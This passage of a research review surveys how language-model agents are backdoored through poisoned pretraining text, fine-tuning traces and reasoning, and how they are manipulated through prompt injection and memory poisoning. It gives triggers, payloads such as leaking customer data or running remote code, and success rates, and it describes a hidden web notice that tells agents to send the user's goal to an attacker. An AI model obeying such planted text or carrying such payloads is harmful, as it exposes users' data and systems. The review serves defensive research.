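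Straight after pretraining, before this clean training, the same attack's success rate averaged 30.2%, with one seed at 1.3% and another at 85.0%. A model at that stage hasn't learned the chat template and can't reliably answer a request with a command. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to do so, and the success rate rose to 92.0%. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by about a percentage point each. In this case, clean fine-tuning left the backdoor in place and gave the model the skill it needed to carry out the harmful action. A developer who tested the pretrained model for this behaviour could easily have missed it.

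### Stating a rule or acting it out

The researchers wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents demonstrate the behaviour through invented dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. Others state the rule in prose, with no assistant dialogue. They look like technical notes, forum answers or records of software changes, and mention in passing that the command belongs with the trigger.

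Stating the rule worked far better than using dialogues. In a model with 4 billion weights, and with the more effective of two triggers, stating the rule succeeded on 92.7% of requests, while the dialogues succeeded on 3.2%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the dialogues teach a habit of replying in a certain way, which later training on thousands of clean dialogues overwrites. The prose teaches something more like a fact about the world. Clean training teaches the agent to use a terminal but never contradicts the false fact, so the agent can still use it. This fits earlier work in which researchers changed what a model treats as true by training it on invented documents. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment measured the agents' commands and not how the models store the association.

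The dialogues were also at a disadvantage because the researchers wrapped them in 32 public chat templates but left out the one the finished agent would use, which they assumed the attacker wouldn't know. An attacker who guessed the template might do better with dialogues than 3.2%.

The prose documents are harder to defend against because they have no common layout to search for, whereas a developer can search pretraining data for text laid out as a conversation with an assistant. Graf and colleagues' rewriting test suggests that rewriting the data may not remove them either, since ordinary claims survived much better than artificial strings. However, nobody has put Hu and colleagues' documents through a rewriting step or a web crawl. Hu and colleagues added them directly to data that FineWeb's makers had already filtered.

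### An ordinary file path or a rare string

One of the two triggers was a row of rare punctuation marks never found in normal text. An attacker must later place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of the AI company where several of the researchers work. A company's employees may well have its name in their file paths, so they can supply the trigger themselves just by asking the agent for help with a file.

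When the poison stated the rule, the path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of requests in the model with 4 billion weights, while the rare-string trigger succeeded on 10.5%. The agents had also learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the success rate was 92.0% on paths that had never appeared in the poison and 92.2% on paths that had.

Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different kinds of requests, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the requests rather than the triggers. They tested the rare string on everyday chores such as checking files and logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything. They tested the path on requests to set up systems. In one published example, the user asks for a remote setup script, and downloading and running a script is a natural answer to that request.

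### What the controls rule out

Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of 300 terminal requests after any stage of later training. When the rare string was removed from the chores used to test it, or replaced by a harmless identifier, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers.

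These controls show that the poison caused the behaviour and that the agents do not show it during everyday work. They are weaker evidence of how narrow the path trigger is, because no test used setup requests that mention a different path, where a false alarm would be most likely. An agent that ran the attacker's code on every setup request would have passed the reported tests.

Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the poisoning. On a set of general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After the full training, 67.2% of the poisoned agents' commands began with the correct word, compared with 64.6% of the clean agent's.

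### One attempt instead of 32

Hu and colleagues count 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For a single request, the rate per attempt is more informative, and it is closer to the attack success rates in most other studies. The table gives both measures for the finished agents, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger and model size (weights) | Rule stated: hit in 32 attempts | Rule stated: single attempt | Dialogues: hit in 32 attempts | Dialogues: single attempt |
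|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| File path, 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A 50.9% chance of running an attacker's code on a single request is still very bad. The rare string triggered the command in only 1.8% of attempts, but those successes were concentrated on a minority of requests. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of requests would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. On those requests, the agent produced it about one time in six. An attacker who could work out what those requests have in common could make the attack succeed more than 1.8% of the time.

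When the poison stated the rule, both triggers succeeded more often in larger models, though results varied widely between seeds. The path trigger succeeded on 24.4% to 83.5% of requests at 1.7 billion weights, and the rare string on 3.8% to 20.0% at 4 billion. For both triggers, the lowest success rate at 4 billion weights was still above the highest at 0.6 billion, but only slightly for the rare string (3.8% against 3.6%).

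Hu and colleagues expect models larger than 4 billion weights to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train any. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. The two experiments used different payloads, model sizes and fine-tuning data, and only one used triggers, so it is unclear which difference matters. Neither trend supports confident predictions about commercial models.

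All the agents were also weak by current standards. The tests allowed only one reply and scored its text without running the commands. A second model judged that 98.5% of the harmful commands counted for the path trigger, and 93.7% of those counted for the rare string, would have worked if run.

### Why 250 documents were not enough

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to implant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, covering both triggers and all three model sizes, but the finished agents never produced the harmful command. For their main result, they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents.

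Part of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens each, while Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. Measured in tokens, 250 of the long documents equal about 2,100 of the short ones, so the fairer comparison is Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents, the rare string and a model of 4 billion weights. In that run, the model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. This was one run with one seed. A run with 50,000 documents had a slightly lower 32-attempt rate, 0.8%, so the difference is probably noise. Without the trigger, the rate on the same requests was zero, so even the small dose seems to have had some lasting effect.

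The rest of the gap probably comes from the harder payload, one exact command instead of gibberish, and from differences in testing. Souly and colleagues tested during pretraining, on plain text like their poison, while Hu and colleagues tested after three further stages of training, in a chat template that didn't appear in the poison. The results don't contradict each other, and 250 shouldn't be quoted as the number of web pages needed to take over an agent.

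It is unclear whether an agent backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, as the gibberish backdoor did, or a fixed share of the data. If it needs a fixed share, poisoning 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token dataset would take about 55 million documents of 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues' extra runs don't settle the question. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens reached the 0.8% already mentioned. The extra clean data may have diluted the poison, or the difference may be luck, given how much results varied between seeds elsewhere.

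Planting even 500,000 documents through comment boxes would take about 13 million comments at Graf and colleagues' survival rates, and their test comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than Hu and colleagues' documents. An attacker who owns websites would have an easier time, but would still have to get the pages crawled and past the filters.

### A trigger that never appears in the data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in its training data. Even a developer who knew the trigger or the payload would not find this kind of poisoning by searching the data for it.

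Their method relies on the fact that different texts can have similar effects on a model's weights. The gradient of the training error for a text gives the direction in which training on that text moves the weights. The researchers calculated this gradient for the secret prompt and response, then searched for other texts whose gradients point the same way. In symbols, they looked for a poisoned text p that maximises

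cos(∇L(s), ∇L(p))

where L is the training error, ∇L its gradient with respect to the weights, and s the secret pair. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Training on enough such texts moves the weights roughly as training on the secret itself would.

Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, which makes the search hard. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore replaced each word of the draft with a blend of possible words, improved the blend step by step, and then drew actual words from it. They designed the poison using one trained model and tested it on another that they trained from scratch with different starting weights.

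They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They wanted to help dataset owners detect unauthorized use of their data. An owner could hide a secret in the dataset, then query someone else's model to check whether it had been trained on that data. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, the probability of the secret showing up this strongly by chance was below 1 in 10⁵⁵.

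The test checks only whether each correct token is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, that would happen by luck about once in 2,500 tries, so a few matches are overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on the data. But such a tiny probability doesn't show that the model gives the secret response whenever someone enters the prompt. For an attack to work, the agent has to choose the harmful action, not just rank it in the top 20.

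The secret prompts were also strings of up to 256 random tokens, which no user would type by accident. The attacker must know the target's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, while Hu and colleagues' attacker needs to know neither. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that planting the secret directly in the data worked better. Indirect poisoning is therefore some way from being a practical attack on an agent, but it shows that searching a dataset for known triggers and payloads can't prove that the dataset is clean.

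### Poison on the public web

The expired-domain attack had been possible for years before Carlini and colleagues described it, so they looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and no evidence of a poisoning attack.

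Since then, people who object to AI companies taking their work have begun to poison data openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 Reddit communities and traced the output of tools that some of their members use or promote. Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed in the communities most divided over AI. People more often talked about altering images so that models learn the wrong thing from them.

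One of the tools, Poison Fountain, dates from December 2025. A website owner who installs it sends AI crawlers to a service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes, different every time. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of its documents by hand and found false facts, faulty logic or misused software functions in 68% of them. Other tools, known as tarpits, keep a crawler following links through an endless supply of generated pages. They are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, but the pages can also end up in training data.

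Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three such sources that people had disclosed on Reddit. The tools' own developers ran all three. Of the documents, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers identified. These counts suggest that the movement's reach in that archive was still small, though they exclude any site that nobody mentioned on Reddit.

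A page in the archive does not necessarily end up in a training set. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the 2025 crawls in FineWeb, the dataset that Hu and colleagues used, and found a single Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's language filter had accepted its nonsense as English with 98.5% confidence. Deliberately planted text from the open web has therefore reached a dataset that developers use for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on it, and a single page of nonsense is very unlikely to change a model.

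This material has no trigger either. Its makers want to waste crawlers' resources or make models worse in general, which is closer to the crude early attacks on spam filters than to a backdoor. Someone planting a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret, and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so public archives can reveal only part of the poisoning.

Planted pages can also affect a chatbot or agent that searches the web while it works. The false text then influences answers when the system retrieves the page, without changing the model's weights. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim therefore hasn't necessarily been poisoned in training. A better test is to ask again with web search switched off, though even if the claim reappears, it may come from honest pages in the training data that repeated it.

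## How is a backdoor planted through an agent's own training traces?

An attacker who can tamper with an agent's fine-tuning traces needs far fewer examples than one who poisons web pages. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to implant a harmful command through pretraining. Fewer traces are needed because they train the model directly on the harmful action, in the format the finished agent will use, and less training follows that could weaken the link between trigger and action.

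### Where the traces come from

Small models are cheap to run, but they handle long tasks poorly until they have trained on many examples of such tasks done well. A teacher model can supply these examples. *SWE-Next* (2026) collected traces of two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, working on software-engineering tasks, then trained open models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights on 3,700 of those traces.

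Developers can also download traces collected by others. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) provides 207,489 traces of two open models writing code in nine programming languages. After training on them, a model with 30 billion weights solved 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. *Orchard* (2026) provides another public collection of 107,000 traces, each about 21,000 tokens long. Developers are unlikely to read all of these traces before training on them, because they total more than two billion tokens.

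Boisvert and colleagues consider several ways to attack this supply chain. An attacker can pose as a data provider and supply poisoned traces, or publish a base model that already has a backdoor. An attacker can also tamper with the websites or tools that a teacher model uses while it records traces, an attack the researchers call environment poisoning.

An attacker who supplies poisoned traces needs to know what the agent's observations look like and which actions its software accepts, because a harmful action in the wrong format won't run. Developers of agent frameworks usually publish both. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or training code.

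### One poisoned trace, step by step

Boisvert and colleagues give an example from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated business. A customer of an online shop asks whether the address on her account and orders is correct. The agent asks for her email address and looks her up.

The lookup tool returns a customer record that ends with a privacy notice and a reference number. The notice is the trigger, but it contains no instructions, and a person checking the trace would probably take it for standard legal text. In the next recorded action, the agent calls another tool to send the customer's name, address and partial payment details to an outside server. It then returns to her order, exchanges a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and confirms a refund of $7.98, and the customer thanks it and leaves.

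In the notation for traces, the attacker has changed one pair:

τ† = (o₁, a₁), …, (o†, a†), …, (oₙ, aₙ)

Here o† is the record with the notice and a† is the leak. Developers usually compute the training error only on the agent's own actions and treat observations as context. The model therefore learns what to do after reading a privacy notice, but doesn't learn to write one.

The harmful call also looks ordinary by itself. Business agents often send data to other services, for example to log a complaint or update a customer database. A reviewer would have to notice that nothing in this customer's request required sending data.

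### The first agent backdoors

Researchers began to plant backdoors in language-model agents around 2024. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models with 6 billion to 13 billion weights to run operating-system commands, navigate websites and shop online. In their "active" attack, the attacker typed the trigger into the request, and the command-line agent downloaded a malicious program. In their "passive" attack, the trigger was in something the agent would read, so the attacker didn't need to be able to give the agent requests. The web agent clicked an invisible button on a page, and the shopping agent bought a particular product whenever that product appeared.

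The payload appeared in at least 85% of triggered tests and never in untriggered ones. Further fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate at 90% or more, although *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to persistence.

Wang and colleagues used at most 500 poisoned examples, but they say these made up 50% of the training data. An outside contributor is unlikely to supply half of a developer's dataset, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against describing the experiment as a case of tiny contamination. The 50% figure is also uncertain, because the same results for the smallest model appear in a second experiment as results for 100% poisoned data. At the lowest share in that experiment, 20%, the command-line attack succeeded every time with one fine-tuning method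 and 35% of the time with another.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, used much smaller shares of poisoned traces. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on traces from six tasks, including about 350 shopping traces, and added as many as 50 poisoned ones. The payload was a preference for Adidas. In one version, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas shoes. In the other, the agent searched normally but chose Adidas shoes whenever they appeared in the results, even if others suited the customer better.

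| Poisoned traces | Success with trigger in the request | Success with trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the top row comes from a clean agent, which sometimes chose Adidas anyway. Triggers in the search results were harder to learn, but they affected the agent's other tasks less. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent's first step stays normal, whereas a trigger in the request changes its behaviour from the start.

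Customers could have noticed that the poisoned agent bought shoes that matched their requests less well. With 50 poisoned traces and the trigger in the request, the score for how well the shoes matched fell from 65 to 48, although the agent completed 94% of sneaker purchases, compared with 86% for the clean agent.

### Corrupting the steps and leaving the answer alone

Yang and colleagues also devised an attack that leaves the answer correct. They write a run as a request q followed by steps ta₁ to ta_N, each of which combines a written thought with an action. The last step gives the answer. The attacker changes the steps in between:

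(q, ta₁*, …, ta*_{N−1}, ta_N)

The asterisks mark the corrupted steps. In the experiment, an agent could choose among three translation services, and the researchers trained it to prefer one of them. The user still gets a correct translation, but whoever runs that service can read the text sent in even a single call.

The poison consisted only of existing traces that used the chosen service. Every trace was an honest record of a correct translation, so this resembles clean-label poisoning, and only the lack of variety in services could reveal the attack. As the share of selected traces rose, the agent called the chosen service more often but completed about as many tasks as before.

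### A hundred poisoned traces

Boisvert and colleagues chose a more harmful payload, which leaks a user's data to an outside server. For τ-Bench, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each and kept 4,000 successful traces. They added poisoned traces, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture, and tested it on 115 other retail tasks, three times each.

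Their second benchmark, WebArena, tests agents that use websites. The training data was a public collection of 45,000 single steps, each with one observation and one action. The researchers copied randomly chosen steps and kept the originals. The only changes to each copy were invisible text added to the page as the trigger and a replacement action that sends the user's goal to the attacker.

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Size relative to the dataset | Attack success rate |
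|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero (the smallest number that worked at all) |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

*Silent Sabotage*, an earlier workshop paper by Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, altered 5% of the collected traces, so the later experiments halved the share needed. The later paper also mentions success above 80% with as little as 2% of the data poisoned. That claim is consistent with the results on WebArena but not on τ-Bench, where 2% produced only three or four leaks in the whole test.

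### Larger models and meaningful triggers

The researchers then fine-tuned four sizes of the same model family on τ-Bench data with 200 poisoned traces.

| Model size (weights) | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

Larger models were no more resistant, and the smallest model was the hardest to poison. But the test used 200 poisoned traces, twice the number that already worked on the 7-billion-weight model, and the attack's success rate was close to 100% on all three larger models. The results therefore don't show whether a 32-billion-weight model needs fewer poisoned traces than a 7-billion-weight one. Answering that would require testing smaller amounts on both.

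The wording of the trigger strongly affected how often the attack succeeded. On WebArena, with 5% poisoning, a trigger of about 100 tokens that read like ordinary accessibility text succeeded 98.2% of the time. A random-looking string of request and session codes of the same length succeeded 8.4% of the time, rising to 59.0% with 25% poisoning. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between a natural file path and a row of rare punctuation, though they tested the two triggers on different requests.

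Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings lack natural language patterns, so the model needs more examples to connect them with an action. They also say that forcing the connection with heavy poisoning makes the agent worse at its tasks, since task success with the 100-token random string fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. The results for a 500-token random string fit this explanation less well. At 25% poisoning, its attack success rate was higher, at 67.9%, and the agent still completed 19.4% of its tasks.

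A trigger that reads naturally is easier to implant and attracts less attention in a dataset. The drawback for the attacker is that a legitimate website might contain similar text and set off the payload by accident.

### Why task success does not reveal the attack

Ordinary test tasks don't contain the trigger, and a run that leaks data can still count as a completed task, like the shopping agent's order of oranges. Fine-tuning on poisoned data can even make the agent better at its job. The 7-billion-weight model completed 22.6% of the τ-Bench tasks before fine-tuning and 35.4% after training on data that included 200 poisoned traces, because almost all of that data consisted of good examples. Boisvert and colleagues found that poisoned agents consistently matched the task success of agents trained only on clean traces.

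Common ways of choosing data don't filter out poisoned traces either. Many developers keep only traces that end in success, but a poisoned trace also ends in success. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an open recipe for training agents on a teacher model's traces, defines the best dataset as the one that produces the highest-scoring agent. A poisoned dataset could meet that definition.

### What the jump between 80 and 100 traces shows

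Twenty more poisoned traces took the attack on τ-Bench from almost never working to almost always working. One possible reason is that the researchers counted actions, and an agent mostly takes the action to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose it is choosing between the leak and one ordinary action, and d is the leak's score minus the other's. The probability of a leak is then

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

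The probability of a leak is 1% at d = −4.6 and 97% at d = 3.5. Each poisoned trace could therefore raise d steadily while the number of leaks stays near zero, until the leak becomes more likely than the ordinary action and then happens nearly every time. This is only a guess, because Boisvert and colleagues report actions and not probabilities. If it is right, an agent that never leaks in tests may start leaking after a few more poisoned traces.

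The jump shows that 100 traces can be enough for a serious payload, and one contributor to a public dataset could easily supply that many. But 80 isn't a safe limit for other agents. Yang and colleagues changed an agent's choice of brand with five to ten traces, and the success rate rose gradually. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples to plant a hidden tool call. Training settings such as the learning rate probably also affect the number needed.

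The result also doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned traces matters or their share of the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues compare it to Souly and colleagues' finding that a roughly constant number is enough, whatever the dataset's size. But Boisvert and colleagues kept the clean dataset at 4,000 traces, so the number and the share rose together. Testing 100 poisoned traces among 40,000 clean ones would separate the two.

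### Coding agents that reason before they act

In these τ-Bench and WebArena experiments, the test tasks were much like those in the training data, and the models did not write out long reasoning before each action. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attacked coding agents that do write out long reasoning, and also tested them on unfamiliar software projects. Their attacker is more powerful than a data vendor because they control the whole fine-tuning process and publish the finished model for others to download.

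The researchers started with about 2,400 traces of correctly solved coding tasks and trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. The trigger was a keyword in a file's name or contents, which the agent would come across during normal work. The payloads were to delete the project, leak the commands the user types, or open the computer to remote control.

With 600 poisoned traces, the attacks succeeded in 86% to 100% of tests on tasks like those in the training data, but in only 33% to 63% on five unfamiliar projects. With 1,200 poisoned traces, success on the unfamiliar projects rose to 84% to 95%. A backdoor that works well on familiar tasks can therefore still fail on new ones. Boisvert and colleagues' figure of 97% for 100 traces comes from familiar tasks, so it may overstate how well so few traces would work elsewhere.

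Syros and colleagues also had to poison the agent's reasoning. In their poisoned traces, the agent mentions the trigger in its written reasoning before the harmful call, then notes that the call is done and returns to the task. For one payload, the leak of typed commands, they removed these remarks and left the 1,200 poisoned traces otherwise unchanged.

| Attack success rate | 4 billion weights, familiar tasks | 4 billion weights, new projects | 9 billion weights, familiar tasks | 9 billion weights, new projects |
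|---|---|---|---|---|
| With poisoned reasoning | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Without it | 1.6% | 1.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% |

The actions of a model of this kind probably depend on the reasoning it has just written, so it is hard to train the model to make harmful calls in general if its reasoning doesn't lead up to them. The larger model learned to make them without the remarks, but only for familiar tasks. The training example that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 also included a thought that mentioned the trigger.

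This requirement makes the attack easier to detect, since anyone who reads the traces or the agent's reasoning as it runs could spot the remarks. Future attacks may not need them. Syros and colleagues cite other research from 2026 in which a model trained in gradual stages produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

### Clean counterexamples and narrower triggers

For every poisoned trace, Syros and colleagues added a counterexample, a copy of the original trace with neither the trigger nor the harmful call, so that the model would learn to produce the payload only when the trigger was present. The payload almost never appeared without the trigger, except in the 9-billion-weight model with the remote-control payload, which misfired in 5% of tests on average. The researchers didn't train a version without counterexamples, so the best evidence that clean examples confine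 a payload to its trigger is still Pallakonda and colleagues' set of 161 runs.

Counterexamples can also teach a narrower condition. In another experiment, the payload was meant to appear only if the keyword was present and the agent had access to a certain tool found in the coding program Claude Code. The counterexamples included traces with only the keyword and traces with only the tool. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of tests on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in a different coding program. An attacker could use this to target the users of one product, and tests in any other program would miss the backdoor.

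Backdoors without this restriction worked in several programs, though less reliably in those that differed from the one used for training. In the smaller model, the success rate fell from 97.0% in Claude Code to 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Codex expects commands in a different format, which probably explains much of the drop.

### Reinforcement learning after the poisoning

Fine-tuning on the poisoned traces made the coding agents worse at ordinary tasks, which a buyer might have noticed. Syros and colleagues then trained the agents briefly with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100 on two coding benchmarks.

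| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, before poisoning | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| After poisoning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| After 12 reinforcement learning steps | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights, before poisoning | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| After poisoning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| After 22 reinforcement learning steps | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

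The backdoor survived in both models, and the way the training works makes that unsurprising. The method has the agent attempt each task several times, then compares each attempt's reward r with those of the whole group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes actions more likely when they come from attempts with a positive advantage. On clean tasks, neither the trigger nor the payload appears, so the rewards contain no information about the payload. Adding the trigger wouldn't necessarily help, because the reward may depend only on whether the task was solved. If four of eight attempts solve a task and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, whether or not it also leaked data. Boisvert and colleagues predicted this problem for any training that rewards only outcomes. They suggest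 that rewarding or penalising individual steps might work better, but they didn't test it.

The evidence that ordinary performance recovered is less convincing. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning regained most or all of the loss, but the larger model's average scores hardly changed, and it recovered only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. The smaller model finished above its original score on one benchmark, but it was compared with a model that had no reinforcement learning, and the same training might have improved a clean model just as much.

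The training was also very short. Each step used eight tasks with eight attempts at each, so even 22 steps amount to about 1,400 attempts. This shows that an attacker can refine a poisoned model without losing the backdoor, but it is little evidence of whether the backdoor would survive if a developer took over the model and trained it for much longer.

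## How does poisoning differ from manipulating an agent's input at run time?

Prompt injection misleads an agent through what it reads while it works and, unlike the attacks described so far, doesn't change the agent's weights. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model that are meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read while doing another person's task, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output.

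Both attacks work because a language model receives all its input, including the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of web pages, as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach the model to give some sources more authority than others, but the model can still follow an instruction from the wrong source.

### From a web page to an unwanted action

Boisvert and colleagues built an indirect injection for agents that use websites. At each step, the agent receives the user's goal, its previous actions and the page's accessibility tree (a simplified text version of the page). It replies with one action, such as a click or a call to an outside service.

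Suppose a user asks an agent for the details of an order. The attacker has added an element to the order page that the browser doesn't display, but the agent finds it in the accessibility tree. The element contains a notice telling AI agents that the site's content is unavailable until they register their goal with a certain service. The notice also includes instructions for calling the service and repeats the warning several times.

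Registering may look necessary to find the order. If the agent accepts the notice, its next action sends the user's goal to the attacker's server. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, this injection worked on an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights 41% of the time. If the site's owner removes the hidden element, the same agent behaves normally on its next visit, but the attacker keeps any data the agent has already sent.

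### What lasts and what can be repaired

Some attacks last longer than a prompt injection without changing the model's weights, because they target what an agent stores. Many agents keep a long-term memory of past tasks and user preferences, and many search a collection of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can plant false records in the memory (memory poisoning) or false documents in the collection (retrieval poisoning). The agent later retrieves the planted text and reads it as part of its input.

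| | Prompt injection | Memory or retrieval poisoning | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While the agent works, or shortly before | Before the agent retrieves the text, often in an earlier session | Before or during training |
| What changes | The context, meaning the text the agent reads | The stored records, and later the context | The weights |
| Access the attacker needs | A way to type to the agent or alter something it reads | Write access to the store, or a way to make the agent write to it | A way to add or alter training examples |
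| How long it lasts | While the text remains in the context or on the page | Until someone deletes the record or the agent stops retrieving it | As long as people use the weights, unless later training removes it |
| Whom it affects | Users whose agents read the text | Everyone whose agent uses the store | Everyone who uses the model, when the trigger appears |
| What an inspector could see | The instructions, on the page or in the agent's logs | The false record, among many honest ones | Odd training examples, but nothing readable in the weights |
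| What repairs it | Removing the text or starting a new session | Deleting the record and anything derived from it | Retraining from clean data, or trying to train the backdoor away |

Researchers group these attacks differently. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a survey of threats to agents by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), classifies prompt injection as input manipulation and backdoors in a model's parameters as model compromise. It also discusses memory poisoning under model compromise, but puts retrieval poisoning in a separate group with attacks on privacy. For someone repairing an agent, knowing where the corruption is stored is more useful than knowing how the attack is classified. Replacing the model would not help if the new one read the same poisoned memory, and erasing the memory would not remove a backdoor from the weights.

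### Planting false examples in a memory

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe AgentPoison as the first backdoor attack on agents that rely on retrieval. The attacker adds a few records to the agent's memory or document collection, without needing to train its model. The payload appears when a user's request contains the trigger.

The store holds pairs of past requests and solutions. A program called an encoder turns each request into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar requests have similar embeddings. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the pairs with the closest embeddings and shows them to the model as examples to imitate. If the examples show a driving agent braking suddenly, the new agent is likely to brake suddenly too.

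The attacker therefore wants the agent to retrieve the planted records whenever the trigger is present and ignore them otherwise. Write E(q + t) for the embedding of a request q with the trigger t added. AgentPoison searches for a trigger that minimises

−(mean distance from E(q + t) to the clusters of clean records) + λ × (mean distance from E(q + t) to the average triggered request)

The first part pushes triggered requests away from requests without the trigger. The second pulls triggered requests together, and λ sets the balance between them. Triggered requests then share a region of the embedding space with the planted records and almost nothing else, so the planted records are the nearest ones to any triggered request. The search also rejects triggers that read unnaturally or rarely produce the harmful action.

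With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the agents retrieved planted records for 82% of triggered requests and carried out the whole attack for 63%. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval rate than to the rate of completed attacks.

The attacker in this experiment has a lot of access. They can write to the store, and they know the encoder's internal workings when they design the trigger, although triggers designed for one encoder often worked on others. They also need the trigger to appear in other people's requests.

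### An attack that needs only questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker much less access. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory or change anyone else's request. The main assumption is that all users share one memory, so what the agent learns from one user can influence its answers to another.

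One of their agents looks up hospital records. Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's records have moved to B's file. If the agent accepts the claim, it includes it in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the question with that reasoning.

A question containing such an odd claim wouldn't closely resemble a doctor's question, so the agent might not retrieve its record later. The attacker therefore asks more questions about A, shortening the added claim each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers as examples and keeps reasoning that A's data is in B's file, even as the claim disappears from the question. Eventually the memory contains an innocent-looking question paired with false reasoning. When a doctor asks something similar about A, the agent retrieves that record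 and copies the mistake.

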